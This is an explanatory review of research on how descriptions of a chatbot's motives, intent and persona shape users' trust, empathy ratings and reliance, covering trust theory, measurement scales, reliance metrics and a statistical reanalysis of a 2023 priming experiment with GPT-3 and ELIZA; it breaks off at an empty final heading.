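# How stated intentions and personas affect users' trust in chatbots

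## What users are told about a chatbot, and what trust means

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. People usually know something about a chatbot before they start using it. They have seen a company's logo at the top of the page, a label such as "tutor" or "companion", and perhaps a warning about mistakes under the text box. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how such information affects people's trust. They usually give everyone the same chatbot, tell different groups different things about it, and compare how the groups judge it and use it. In related experiments, they keep the task the same and vary the personality the chatbot displays.

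Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, in the mid-1960s. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and rebuilt the pieces with a stock phrase, so that "It seems that you hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, observed that the program performed best when people were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who hears about a long boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats" does not seem ignorant, because the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA's questions had no purpose except the one users assumed. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that people kept confiding in the program even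 after its workings were explained, and that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, insisted that he leave the room while she used it. These observations are anecdotes, with no comparison group. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never meant to invent a chatbot and built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine in conversation.

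In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran controlled comparisons under the slogan "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that people judging a computer's performance gave praise from others more weight than self-praise, just as they do with humans. People were also polite to computers, rating one more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when the questions came from another machine or on paper. Nass et al. counted this among their main evidence. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, needed only a minimal set of cues to give a computer a dominant or submissive personality in a study of 48 people. A label alone also had an effect. *Talking body*, a later paper on voice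 and embodiment, recounts that people saw a computer more positively when the experimenters had called it a teammate. It is less clear how far these findings still hold. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human, which suggests that the effect may be limited to new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect should therefore still apply to chatbots, since they are new and give richer social cues, although they become less new every year.

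### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about savings. Someone could tell customers four different kinds of things about it.

A *stated motive* is a claim about what the chatbot itself wants, such as "this assistant cares about your financial wellbeing". In 2023 researchers at MIT varied the stated motive, telling people that a chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. A *stated intent* is a claim about what the people behind the chatbot want it to achieve, such as "the bank built this assistant to sell its savings accounts". A *persona* is the role, name and personality that designers give the chatbot, either through a description ("Meet Sam, your friendly money coach") or through its way of talking. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people come to rely on machines, contrasts software messages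 worded "You should definitely do this" with ones worded "Perhaps you should do this". A *self-description* is text about the chatbot in its own messages or on its interface, such as the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) discuss this notice as something that may make users more cautious.

When a description of any of these sets the user's expectations before the conversation starts, researchers call it a *priming statement*. The term is a little misleading, because "priming" comes from older experiments with subliminal or incidental cues, while users read these statements openly and can disagree with them.

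A bank's chatbot can be friendly, "caring" and built to sell without contradiction, because friendliness describes its manner, caring describes a supposed inner state of the software, and selling is the bank's purpose. A customer who reads only that the chatbot is friendly and caring may well conclude that its advice is impartial, and the conversation might not correct that impression.

Gulati and Oliver (2026) base their argument in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* on this gap. They propose that people should think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the organisation that deploys them. The work is a position paper with no new data, and it doesn't give enough evidence for its claim that these objectives rarely match users' wellbeing. It is hard to dispute the narrower point that a conversation's warmth is almost no evidence of who benefits from it.

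Writing earlier about industrial machines, Lee and See said that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may still attribute motives to it as it acquires human traits such as speech. So a user who senses an intention behind a chatbot could be attributing it to either the program or its makers. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this distinction in an experiment. They gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

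"This chatbot wants to persuade you" and "the company wants this chatbot to persuade you" are different experimental treatments, and a result for one may not apply to the other. "The company" can also be ambiguous, since a bank may rent its language model from a developer and a sponsor may pay for the placement of certain products. Hannig and colleagues studied a university chatbot that used a bought-in model but carried the university's own logo. They expected users to take the logo as a sign that the provider was benevolent.

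### Trust, reliance and calibration

The definition of trust that researchers use most was written for people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions ...". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters, and is willing to depend on that whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Lee and See instead define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both definitions involve risk, so *trust* in a chatbot is the willingness to depend on it when something could go wrong.

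Trust is easily confused with two related concepts. *Perceived trustworthiness* is a user's judgement that the chatbot is able, honest and well-meaning, whether or not it is. *Reliance* is whether the user follows the chatbot's answer, checks it or ignores it. Lee and See arrange such concepts in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived trustworthiness comes first in that sequence, then trust, and reliance comes last. Researchers can measure perceived trustworthiness with questionnaires, but they have to observe behaviour to measure reliance.

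People can rely on a chatbot they trust very little. A student who thinks a chatbot is often wrong may still copy its summary because her essay is due in an hour. Lee and See list workload, effort and time pressure among the things that shape reliance alongside trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar situation between people, in which an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because he has no alternative. And if a bad summary would do the student no harm, she is not vulnerable, so the question of trust hardly arises. A researcher who only counts how often users follow a chatbot's answers could not distinguish these cases from trust.

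The opposite case is a user who finds the chatbot kind but checks every answer. She has high *perceived empathy*, meaning she judges that the chatbot understands and cares, whether or not it does. But Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a failure to take the risk, so her behaviour does not count as trusting. Perhaps she considers the chatbot well-meaning but incompetent, like the mentor in their paper who wants to help a protégé but does not know whom in the company to talk to, and damages the protégé's career. Or she may trust it a fair amount but have a lot at stake. In their model, people act on trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive, so a person with the same level of trust in both cases might accept a film recommendation but double-check a drug dose. Her checking alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

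Empathy also differs from good will. Gulati and Oliver include empathy and active listening among the skills that make salespeople persuasive, and a customer can feel understood by someone who is steering her towards the wrong account. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger": everyone can predict the reaction, so nobody brings bad news. A chatbot that always recommends the bank's own product is predictable in the same way.

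*Calibration* is how closely a user's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches what the system warrants. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their examples show that both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Good calibration also has to be fairly fine-grained, because a chatbot that explains compound interest reliably may still give unreliable tax advice.

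When an experiment has two groups use the same chatbot for the same task, and a priming statement leads one group to trust it more, at most one group's trust can match how trustworthy the chatbot is for that task. A statement that raises trust therefore does not necessarily help users, and one that lowers it may help them.

### The grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons for judging another party trustworthy to ability, integrity and benevolence. *Ability* means skill in the relevant domain. *Integrity* means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. *Benevolence* means wanting to do good to that person, apart from any profit motive. For example, a mentor may know the profession and keep his word but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess her mistakes to him.

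For machines, Lee and See use the terms *performance*, *process* and *purpose*, which Lee and Neville Moray introduced in 1992. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) summarizes these as what automation does, how it operates and why someone developed it. Lee and See needed different terms for machines because, as *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) explains, benevolence arguably requires intention, which the machines of the time lacked.

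| Trust in a person | Trust in a machine | The user's question | The bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What does it do, and how well? | Does it quote the right interest rate? |
| Integrity | Process | How does it work? | Does it compare accounts by a fair method? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Why did someone build it? | Did the bank build it to help savers or to sell to them? |

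Purpose, the last row of the table, applies less well to chatbots than the other rows do. Lee and See define it as the degree to which people use the automation within the designers' intent, and they say that operators who know this intent will tend to trust the machine to achieve the goals it was designed for. This works in a pasteurisation plant, where designer and operator want the same thing, but works badly for a sales chatbot. Learning that a bank built its chatbot to sell accounts gives a customer reason to trust it to sell accounts, but not to serve the customer's interests. Hannig and colleagues define purpose more loosely, as the intentions of the developer or deployer, which makes more sense when those intentions may conflict with the user's. Benevolence in the strict sense of Mayer and colleagues is a very high standard for such chatbots, since one that helps savers only because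 satisfied savers buy more would not meet it.

Stated intent is evidence of a chatbot's purpose but reveals little about its performance. A chatbot may quote interest rates correctly or incorrectly whether it was built to sell or purely out of kindness. People seem able to distinguish purpose from performance to some extent. When Lee and Moray had participants rate their trust in a simulated pasteurisation system, changes in how well the system performed explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the ratings of process or purpose. But Lee and See also describe people drawing inferences from one ground for trust to another, from the designer's intent to the likely mechanism and from the mechanism to the likely results. So if users rate a chatbot as less competent after reading that it is meant to sell, they have inferred the lower competence from its stated purpose.

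A bank that openly admits its sales goal gives customers a reason to doubt its benevolence but also some evidence of its integrity, because the admission is honest. The theory does not determine which will affect trust more.

### Mental models

A *mental model* is a person's picture of what a thing is and how it works, which they use to predict what it will do. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a search engine expects it to look things up, someone who pictures it as a friend expects loyalty, and someone who pictures it as a salesperson discounts its praise for the product. These pictures are always incomplete. Lee and See point out that when a system is too complex to understand fully, people rely on categories, reputation and feeling. A priming statement can supply any of these before the user sees an answer.

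Some older evidence suggests that what people are told about a machine affects their trust in it. Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to become important to trust between people only slowly, because it takes time to find out whether someone means well. But in an experiment by Muir and Moray, which Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose had high trust in that purpose from the start, before they had much experience of the machine's performance. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but in another experiment in the same review, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowdown.

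Neither experiment involved a chatbot, so first impressions of chatbots may work differently. They could last longer, because a wrong answer in fluent prose may go unnoticed, whereas an operator can often see that a pump has failed. But a flattering introduction can also backfire, since Lee and See report that people who expect perfect automation may abandon it once they discover that it is imperfect. Users' responses may also change with experience. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a recent extension of Nass's theory in which frequent users gradually develop separate social habits for machines and stop applying the ones they use with people.

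## How trust, empathy and reliance are measured

Asking people whether they trust a chatbot is easier and far more common than watching what they do with its answers. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

### Rating scales

The shortest questionnaire is a single question. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, had 115 Edinburgh students rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Frequent users averaged 3.43 and infrequent users 2.85. Single items are quick, so researchers can repeat them after every answer, but respondents have to decide what the question is about. The same students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and much less for generating citations, so a 3 might be an average over several tasks. It might also come from someone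 who thinks the chatbot is competent but ill-intentioned, or well-intentioned but incompetent. This ambiguity matters here because a stated motive or intent should mainly affect what people believe about the chatbot's purpose.

The most popular longer questionnaire is a 12-item scale by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They derived it from clusters of words that people link to trust in machines. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". The other five express suspicion, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output". To get a single trust score, researchers reverse-code the suspicion items, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average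 all twelve.

Reverse-coding treats suspicion as simply the absence of trust. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. When the chatbot behaved badly, it claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. In the original work, trust and distrust had been almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95. Here the correlation was −0.70, and a statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better. The researchers acknowledge that negatively worded questions can produce a second factor on any topic, because some people misread them. They still advise reporting two scores, which seems right because a combined score can hide large differences between people. A newcomer with no opinion of chatbots might give every item a 2, while an experienced user who trusts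 the chatbot for some tasks and distrusts it for others might give every item a 6. Their combined scores would be 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the midpoint.

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, reports that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. The skew should affect all groups alike, so it is a bigger problem for claims about how much people trust a system than for comparisons between groups.

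*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, describes Moritz Körber's 19-item scale, which has a subscale called "Intention of Developers". This subscale measures almost exactly what a stated intent should change, but according to the review, past studies have concentrated on the subscales for reliability and trust.

Other scales follow Mayer and colleagues' division of trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Mayer and James Davis wrote one in 1999 for employees judging their managers, and researchers have since adapted it to machines. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, print a version for a robot. An ability item reads "The robot is capable of performing its tasks", a benevolence item "The robot is concerned about my welfare", and an integrity item "Sound principles seem to guide the robot's behavior". They dropped original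 items that made no sense for a machine, such as one about going out of its way to help, and kept only three of the six integrity items. These scales measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust, but they are the most informative ones for this subject because researchers can use them to tell whether a statement about motives changed beliefs about benevolence alone or about ability as well.

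### When ratings reflect the user's own results

Gurney and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with benevolence ratings. They reanalysed two experiments in which people searched a series of possibly dangerous places with a simulated robot. The robot scouted each place first and advised the player whether to put on protective gear. Players wanted to be quick, but they died in the game if they entered a dangerous place without the gear. A script fixed which recommendations were right, so players with the same version of the robot got equally good advice and differed only in whether they followed it.

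Players who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the analysis accounted for the robot's version and how often they had followed its advice. Each extra correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the 7-point benevolence scale in the first experiment (199 people, 24 choices) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people, 45 choices). A player with ten more correct choices would therefore be expected to rate the robot about one point higher. The results for ability and integrity were weaker and less consistent.

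The researchers' preferred explanation is that people who did well felt good and gave the robot some of the credit. But the result is only a correlation, and players who warmed to the robot early may have chosen better because they paid closer attention to its explanations. In a chatbot experiment, random assignment would deal with part of the problem by spreading good and bad luck evenly across the groups. It wouldn't help if the chatbot's description itself changed how well people did. If people who read that a chatbot is caring follow more of its good advice and get better results, their higher benevolence ratings could come from those results as well as from the description. Collecting the ratings before people learn how they did would reduce this risk.

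### Perceived empathy

The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (2024) has ten items, which users answer on sliders from 0 to 100 after an interaction. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists all ten. Six items form a factor called emotional responsiveness, with statements such as "The system considered my mental state" and "The system sympathized with me". The other four form a factor called understanding and trust. Three of these are about whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is "I trusted the system".

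The empathy score partly measures trust. If a study reports that users who found a chatbot more empathetic also trusted it more, part of that correlation comes from this overlap. Researchers can avoid this by using only the six emotional items.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) varied the "thinking" that a chatbot displayed to users, and its results give an idea of typical scores. Emotionally supportive thinking averaged 49 on emotional responsiveness, compared with 39 for thinking that stressed expertise and 35 for no visible thinking. Conversations about feelings scored 45 and conversations about habits 37, so scores from different kinds of conversation are hard to compare. Scores from different countries are also hard to compare. When Schmidmaier and colleagues compared English-speaking and Chinese participants, the two groups rated empathic behaviour about equally, but the Chinese participants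 rated unempathic behaviour substantially higher.

### Taking advice

Researchers usually observe reliance by watching what people do with advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, people first answered a question alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. Researchers often report the *agreement fraction*, which is how often the final answer matches the advice, and the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the advice. Agreement is the weaker measure of reliance because it also counts people who would have given the same answer without the advice.

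For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures what fraction of the way a person moves from their first estimate towards a chatbot's suggestion. If someone estimates that a town has 40 shops, the chatbot suggests 60, and the person settles on 55, the weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice. Someone who goes from 59 to 57 after the same advice scores −2, and for someone who starts at 60 the formula divides by zero. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the advice was any good.

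Asking people to answer before they see advice may change how they view it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests this as a possible reason its results differed from those of an earlier study. This method also differs from everyday use, since few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The *over-reliance* rate is the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that users accept, and the *under-reliance* rate is the share of its correct answers that they reject.

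A hypothetical example shows why studies need both rates. A chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of users reads description A beforehand, and another reads description B. Any user who rejects an answer chooses the opposite one.

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
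| All answers accepted | 82 | 92 |
| Under-reliance rate | 8/80 = 10% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 10/20 = 50% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 72 + 10 = 82 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

Description B makes users accept ten more answers, four right and six wrong, so they make two fewer correct decisions overall. They do no better than if they had accepted every answer. A study that reported only acceptance would make B look like the more helpful description.

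These rates include cases in which the user and the AI happened to agree, so some researchers count only cases in which the two disagreed at first. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) did this in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, with 223 dermatologists who classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. When the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

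Researchers can calculate such figures only if they know which advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) controls this by using chatbots whose advice is always right, right half the time or always wrong. It records how far the chatbot persuades people and how much they say they trust it.

### Checking sources and risking money

Whether people check an answer is another sign of reliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension logged the pages that participants opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, so an average would describe hardly anyone in the sample. This split also suggests that checking is largely a personal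 habit, which a sentence about the chatbot may not change much. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measures scrutiny of the answer itself by having participants flag errors in the AI's reasoning.

Records of real conversations are less informative about this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records contain what users say next but mostly leave out what users believe and later decide.

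A third approach puts money at stake. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a trust game in which a participant starts with 100 points, worth real money, and chooses how many to send to an AI. The points sent are tripled, and the AI decides how many to return. If a participant sends 60, they keep 40 and the AI receives 180. They finish with 130 if the AI returns 90, and with 40 if it returns nothing. The game fits the definition of trust well because the participant really is vulnerable, but the amount sent also depends on how much a person likes gambling. The researchers also told everyone that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Because this stated motive is unfriendly, the amounts sent may be a poor guide to how much people trust an AI they meet without such an introduction.

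*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used donations to measure behaviour. Participants rated chatbot advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but final donations did not differ between those who had a chatbot's advice, a human's advice or none. Trust may still have affected behaviour. When chatbots and humans suggested an amount, it was nearly the same (about £37 and £36), so donations would have been similar even if people had followed the adviser they trusted more.

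### Comparing groups

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference between two groups into *Cohen's d*, which is the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had people read about a virtual assistant that had previously recommended either a good or a bad phone plan. Average trust on the Jian scale was 5.03 after the good recommendation and 3.38 after the bad one, with standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.85. The difference is 1.65 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.86, so *d* is 1.9.

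By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means about 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, while a d of 1.9 means 97% do. McGrath's readers learned that the assistant had let them down before, and a sentence about a chatbot's motives is unlikely to have as large an effect.

A *manipulation check* tests whether the treatment worked as intended. Yazan and colleagues had users rate the warmth of a warm chatbot and a neutral one. The warm chatbot averaged 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.78, a d of about 0.8. The check succeeded, but users found even the "neutral" chatbot fairly warm, so the study compared two degrees of warmth.

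For priming statements, the check should test whether people believed the statement as well as whether they remember it, because they can remember it without believing it. In the donation study, everyone with a chatbot adviser believed it was a chatbot, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. Researchers may want to drop the sceptics or regroup people by what they came to believe, as happened with the caring and manipulative chatbots. But sceptics probably differ from believers in other ways, so such comparisons lose the benefit of random assignment.

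A study that finds no significant difference between groups doesn't show that the description had no effect, since a small study can easily miss a real one. An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is negligible. The researchers first decide which effects would be too small to matter, for example any d between −0.2 and 0.2. Then they calculate the range of effects that fit the data, usually as a 90% confidence interval, and call the effect negligible only if the whole range lies inside those limits. For example, if a study found a d of 0.05 with 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.38, which is too wide to show that the effect is negligible. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from about −0.02 to 0.12, which is inside the limits. Researchers have to set the limits before seeing the data, because otherwise they could make almost any effect count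 as negligible by choosing wide enough limits.

*Demand effects* occur when participants answer as they think the researcher wants. Experiments with priming statements are especially prone to them. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulative can easily guess the hypothesis when asked to rate the item "The system is deceptive". Her rating would look the same whether the priming statement had changed her belief or she was only trying to be helpful. Showing each participant only one description makes the purpose of the study harder to guess. Real stakes also help, because participants then stand to lose something by answering to please the researcher. A subtler risk, which Gurney and colleagues mention, is that asking about a machine's benevolence may itself lead people to attribute human traits to it.

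### How well ratings predict behaviour

Evidence on whether trust ratings predict reliance is mixed, but on the whole the link looks weak. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that some earlier studies found a strong relationship between the two, while others found a marked gap, which one team working with a conversational bot called the "trust reliance paradox". In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people depended more on a system when its reliability rose and less when it fell, but their trust ratings did not change.

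Among the dermatologists, differences in rated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Smaller studies have recorded cases of reliance without trust. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), four participants gave a cybersecurity chatbot very low trust ratings but followed its advice, while five others with low ratings did not. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied heavily on AI, partly because asking it involves fewer social barriers than asking a human expert. These findings come from interviews and students thinking aloud, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

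Yazan and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that reported trust is linked to reliance. People with more trust in chatbots agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to open other sources. But people answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have inferred their trust from what they had just done. McGrath and colleagues found an even closer link, with models that included trust scores explaining over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. These intentions concerned imaginary situations, though, and people reported them on the same questionnaire as their trust.

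A trust rating of a specific chatbot on a specific task probably predicts behaviour better than a rating of AI in general. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance in earlier studies, so it takes a new trust rating after each decision to predict the next one. But trust ratings cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis make this point about all subjective measures.

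When a small experiment finds that a description changed trust but not reliance, the effect on reliance may have been too small for it to detect. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that a description raises trust by a d of 0.5, that the correlation between trust and reliance is 0.24, as it was for the dermatologists, and that the description affects reliance only through trust. Reliance would then rise by a d of about 0.12, and a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) compared chatbot personalities with 50 people in each group and measured only ratings. Groups of that size can be enough for ratings, but a study of reliance would miss an effect of 0.12 about nine times in ten.

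## Telling users that a chatbot is caring, manipulative or without motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports the founding experiment on stated motives, in which 310 people tried out a mental health companion and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, each person read one of three randomly assigned statements about the chatbot's motives. Then 160 of them talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3, a language model that is now several generations old, and the other 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s.

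Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* paraphrases the statements. One group read that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives. Another read that its training had given it empathy. The third read that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. Because the third statement combined manipulation with selling, some people may have reacted more to the selling. No group used the chatbot without an introduction. The "no motives" group is the closest to a control, but its statement may have lowered expectations, which would make the caring statement look more powerful than it is.

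The conversations lasted between 10 and 30 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on single items such as "The agent is trustworthy" and "The agent is empathetic". The experiment measured perceived trustworthiness and empathy but did not measure reliance, because nobody had to act on the chatbot's advice.

### What the statements changed

The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction* gives mean ratings by assigned group. The table shows the main ones for GPT-3, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

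| Rating (1–7) | Caring | No motives | Manipulative | *d*, caring vs manipulative | *d*, caring vs no motives | *d*, manipulative vs no motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

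The caring group rated the chatbot 1.32 points more trustworthy than the manipulative group did. With a pooled standard deviation of about 1.66, that gives a *d* of 0.8, a large effect for a short text about an identical chatbot. The supplement doesn't give group sizes, but the decimals of the means fit groups of 54 (caring), 54 (no motives) and 52 (manipulative). With groups that small, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. The difference between caring and no motives is much less certain, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a chatbot more after reading that it cares than after reading that it manipulates, but it doesn't establish that calling a chatbot caring raises trust above a neutral description.

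By contrast, the caring statement accounted for most of the difference in empathy ratings. People who had read the warning found the chatbot nearly as empathetic as people who had read that it had no motives. This fits the distinction between empathy and good will. But each rating used a single item and each group had only about 50 people, so the contrast between the two ratings could partly be due to chance.

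The supplement reports 22 comparisons between the assigned groups for GPT-3, covering the conversation's length, the chatbot's qualities, its usefulness and how demanding the task felt. With that many comparisons, one or two should be significant by chance. At a stricter threshold that allows for this (0.05 divided by 22, or about 0.002), the groups differed significantly only in their ratings of trustworthiness and empathy. The differences in ratings of advice and willingness to recommend did not meet the stricter threshold, and ratings of "The agent was generally helpful" did not differ significantly even at the usual one. What users were told about the chatbot also made no detectable difference to how long they talked or whether they found it repetitive or nonsensical.

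With ELIZA, neither trust nor any other rating of the chatbot differed significantly between the groups. Mean trustworthiness was 1.83 in the caring group, 1.88 in the no-motives group and 2.02 in the manipulative group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that statements matter more for more sophisticated chatbots. The gap in trust between the caring and manipulative groups was about 1.5 points larger with GPT-3 (standard error about 0.4), which supports a real difference between the two programs. The reason for this difference is less clear. ELIZA's scores were so low that the warning about manipulation could hardly lower them. The caring statement could have raised them a lot, but perhaps people don't believe that a program cares when it keeps repeating itself (ELIZA averaged over 6 out of 7 for repetitiveness).

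The ELIZA results also suggest that demand effects, where participants give the answers they think researchers want, don't explain everything. If they did, ELIZA's ratings should have changed too, because its users had read the same statements and could guess the hypothesis just as easily. Demand effects could still have influenced the GPT-3 ratings, since an obliging answer was at least believable there.

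Oddly, people who had read that ELIZA was caring reported more frustration (14.4 on a 20-point scale) than people who had read that it was manipulative (11.4). Perhaps a kind description makes a poor chatbot more annoying, but the study made so many comparisons that the difference may also be due to chance.

### Who believed the statements

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people in the caring group believed the statement they were given, compared with 79% in the neutral group and 44% in the manipulative group. Ruby Liu, one of the lead authors, suggests in the article that the warning given to the manipulative group prompted people to form their own opinion. The article also suggests that people may try to "see the good" in an AI as they do in other people. Scientific American reports that a majority in all three groups had an experience in line with the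 statement, which is hard to reconcile with the 44% figure.

Even 44% looks too high. After the conversation, participants chose the chatbot's motive from a list: none, caring, manipulative or malicious, or something else. In the GPT-3 experiment, the mean ratings from those who chose "manipulative" are all multiples of 1/16, allowing for rounding, which suggests that 16 people chose it. Even if all 16 had read the warning, they would be only 31% of the 52 people who did. The same arithmetic for ELIZA gives at most 17 out of 47, or 36%. The researchers may have counted belief differently. The 88% can't describe both chatbots, because only about 15 of ELIZA's 150 users thought it had caring motives, so it probably refers to GPT-3 alone.

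Whichever figure is right, most people who read that the chatbot was manipulative did not end up believing it. As a group, though, they rated it 0.78 points less trustworthy than the neutral group did. The warning affected trustworthiness at least as much as the caring statement did.

There are two ways to reconcile this. Liu's remark suggests that a warning may make people more suspicious in general, so that even those who saw no manipulation gave trust ratings about a point lower. Alternatively, the warning may have strongly affected the minority who accepted it and had little effect on the rest. If all 16 people who perceived manipulation were in the warned group, the other 36 in that group gave an average trust rating of 4.44, close to the neutral group's 4.59. That seems to favour the second explanation, but people who saw no manipulation despite the warning were probably easier to please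 to begin with, so comparing them with the whole neutral group is unfair. The published figures can't show which explanation is right.

### Assigned and perceived motives

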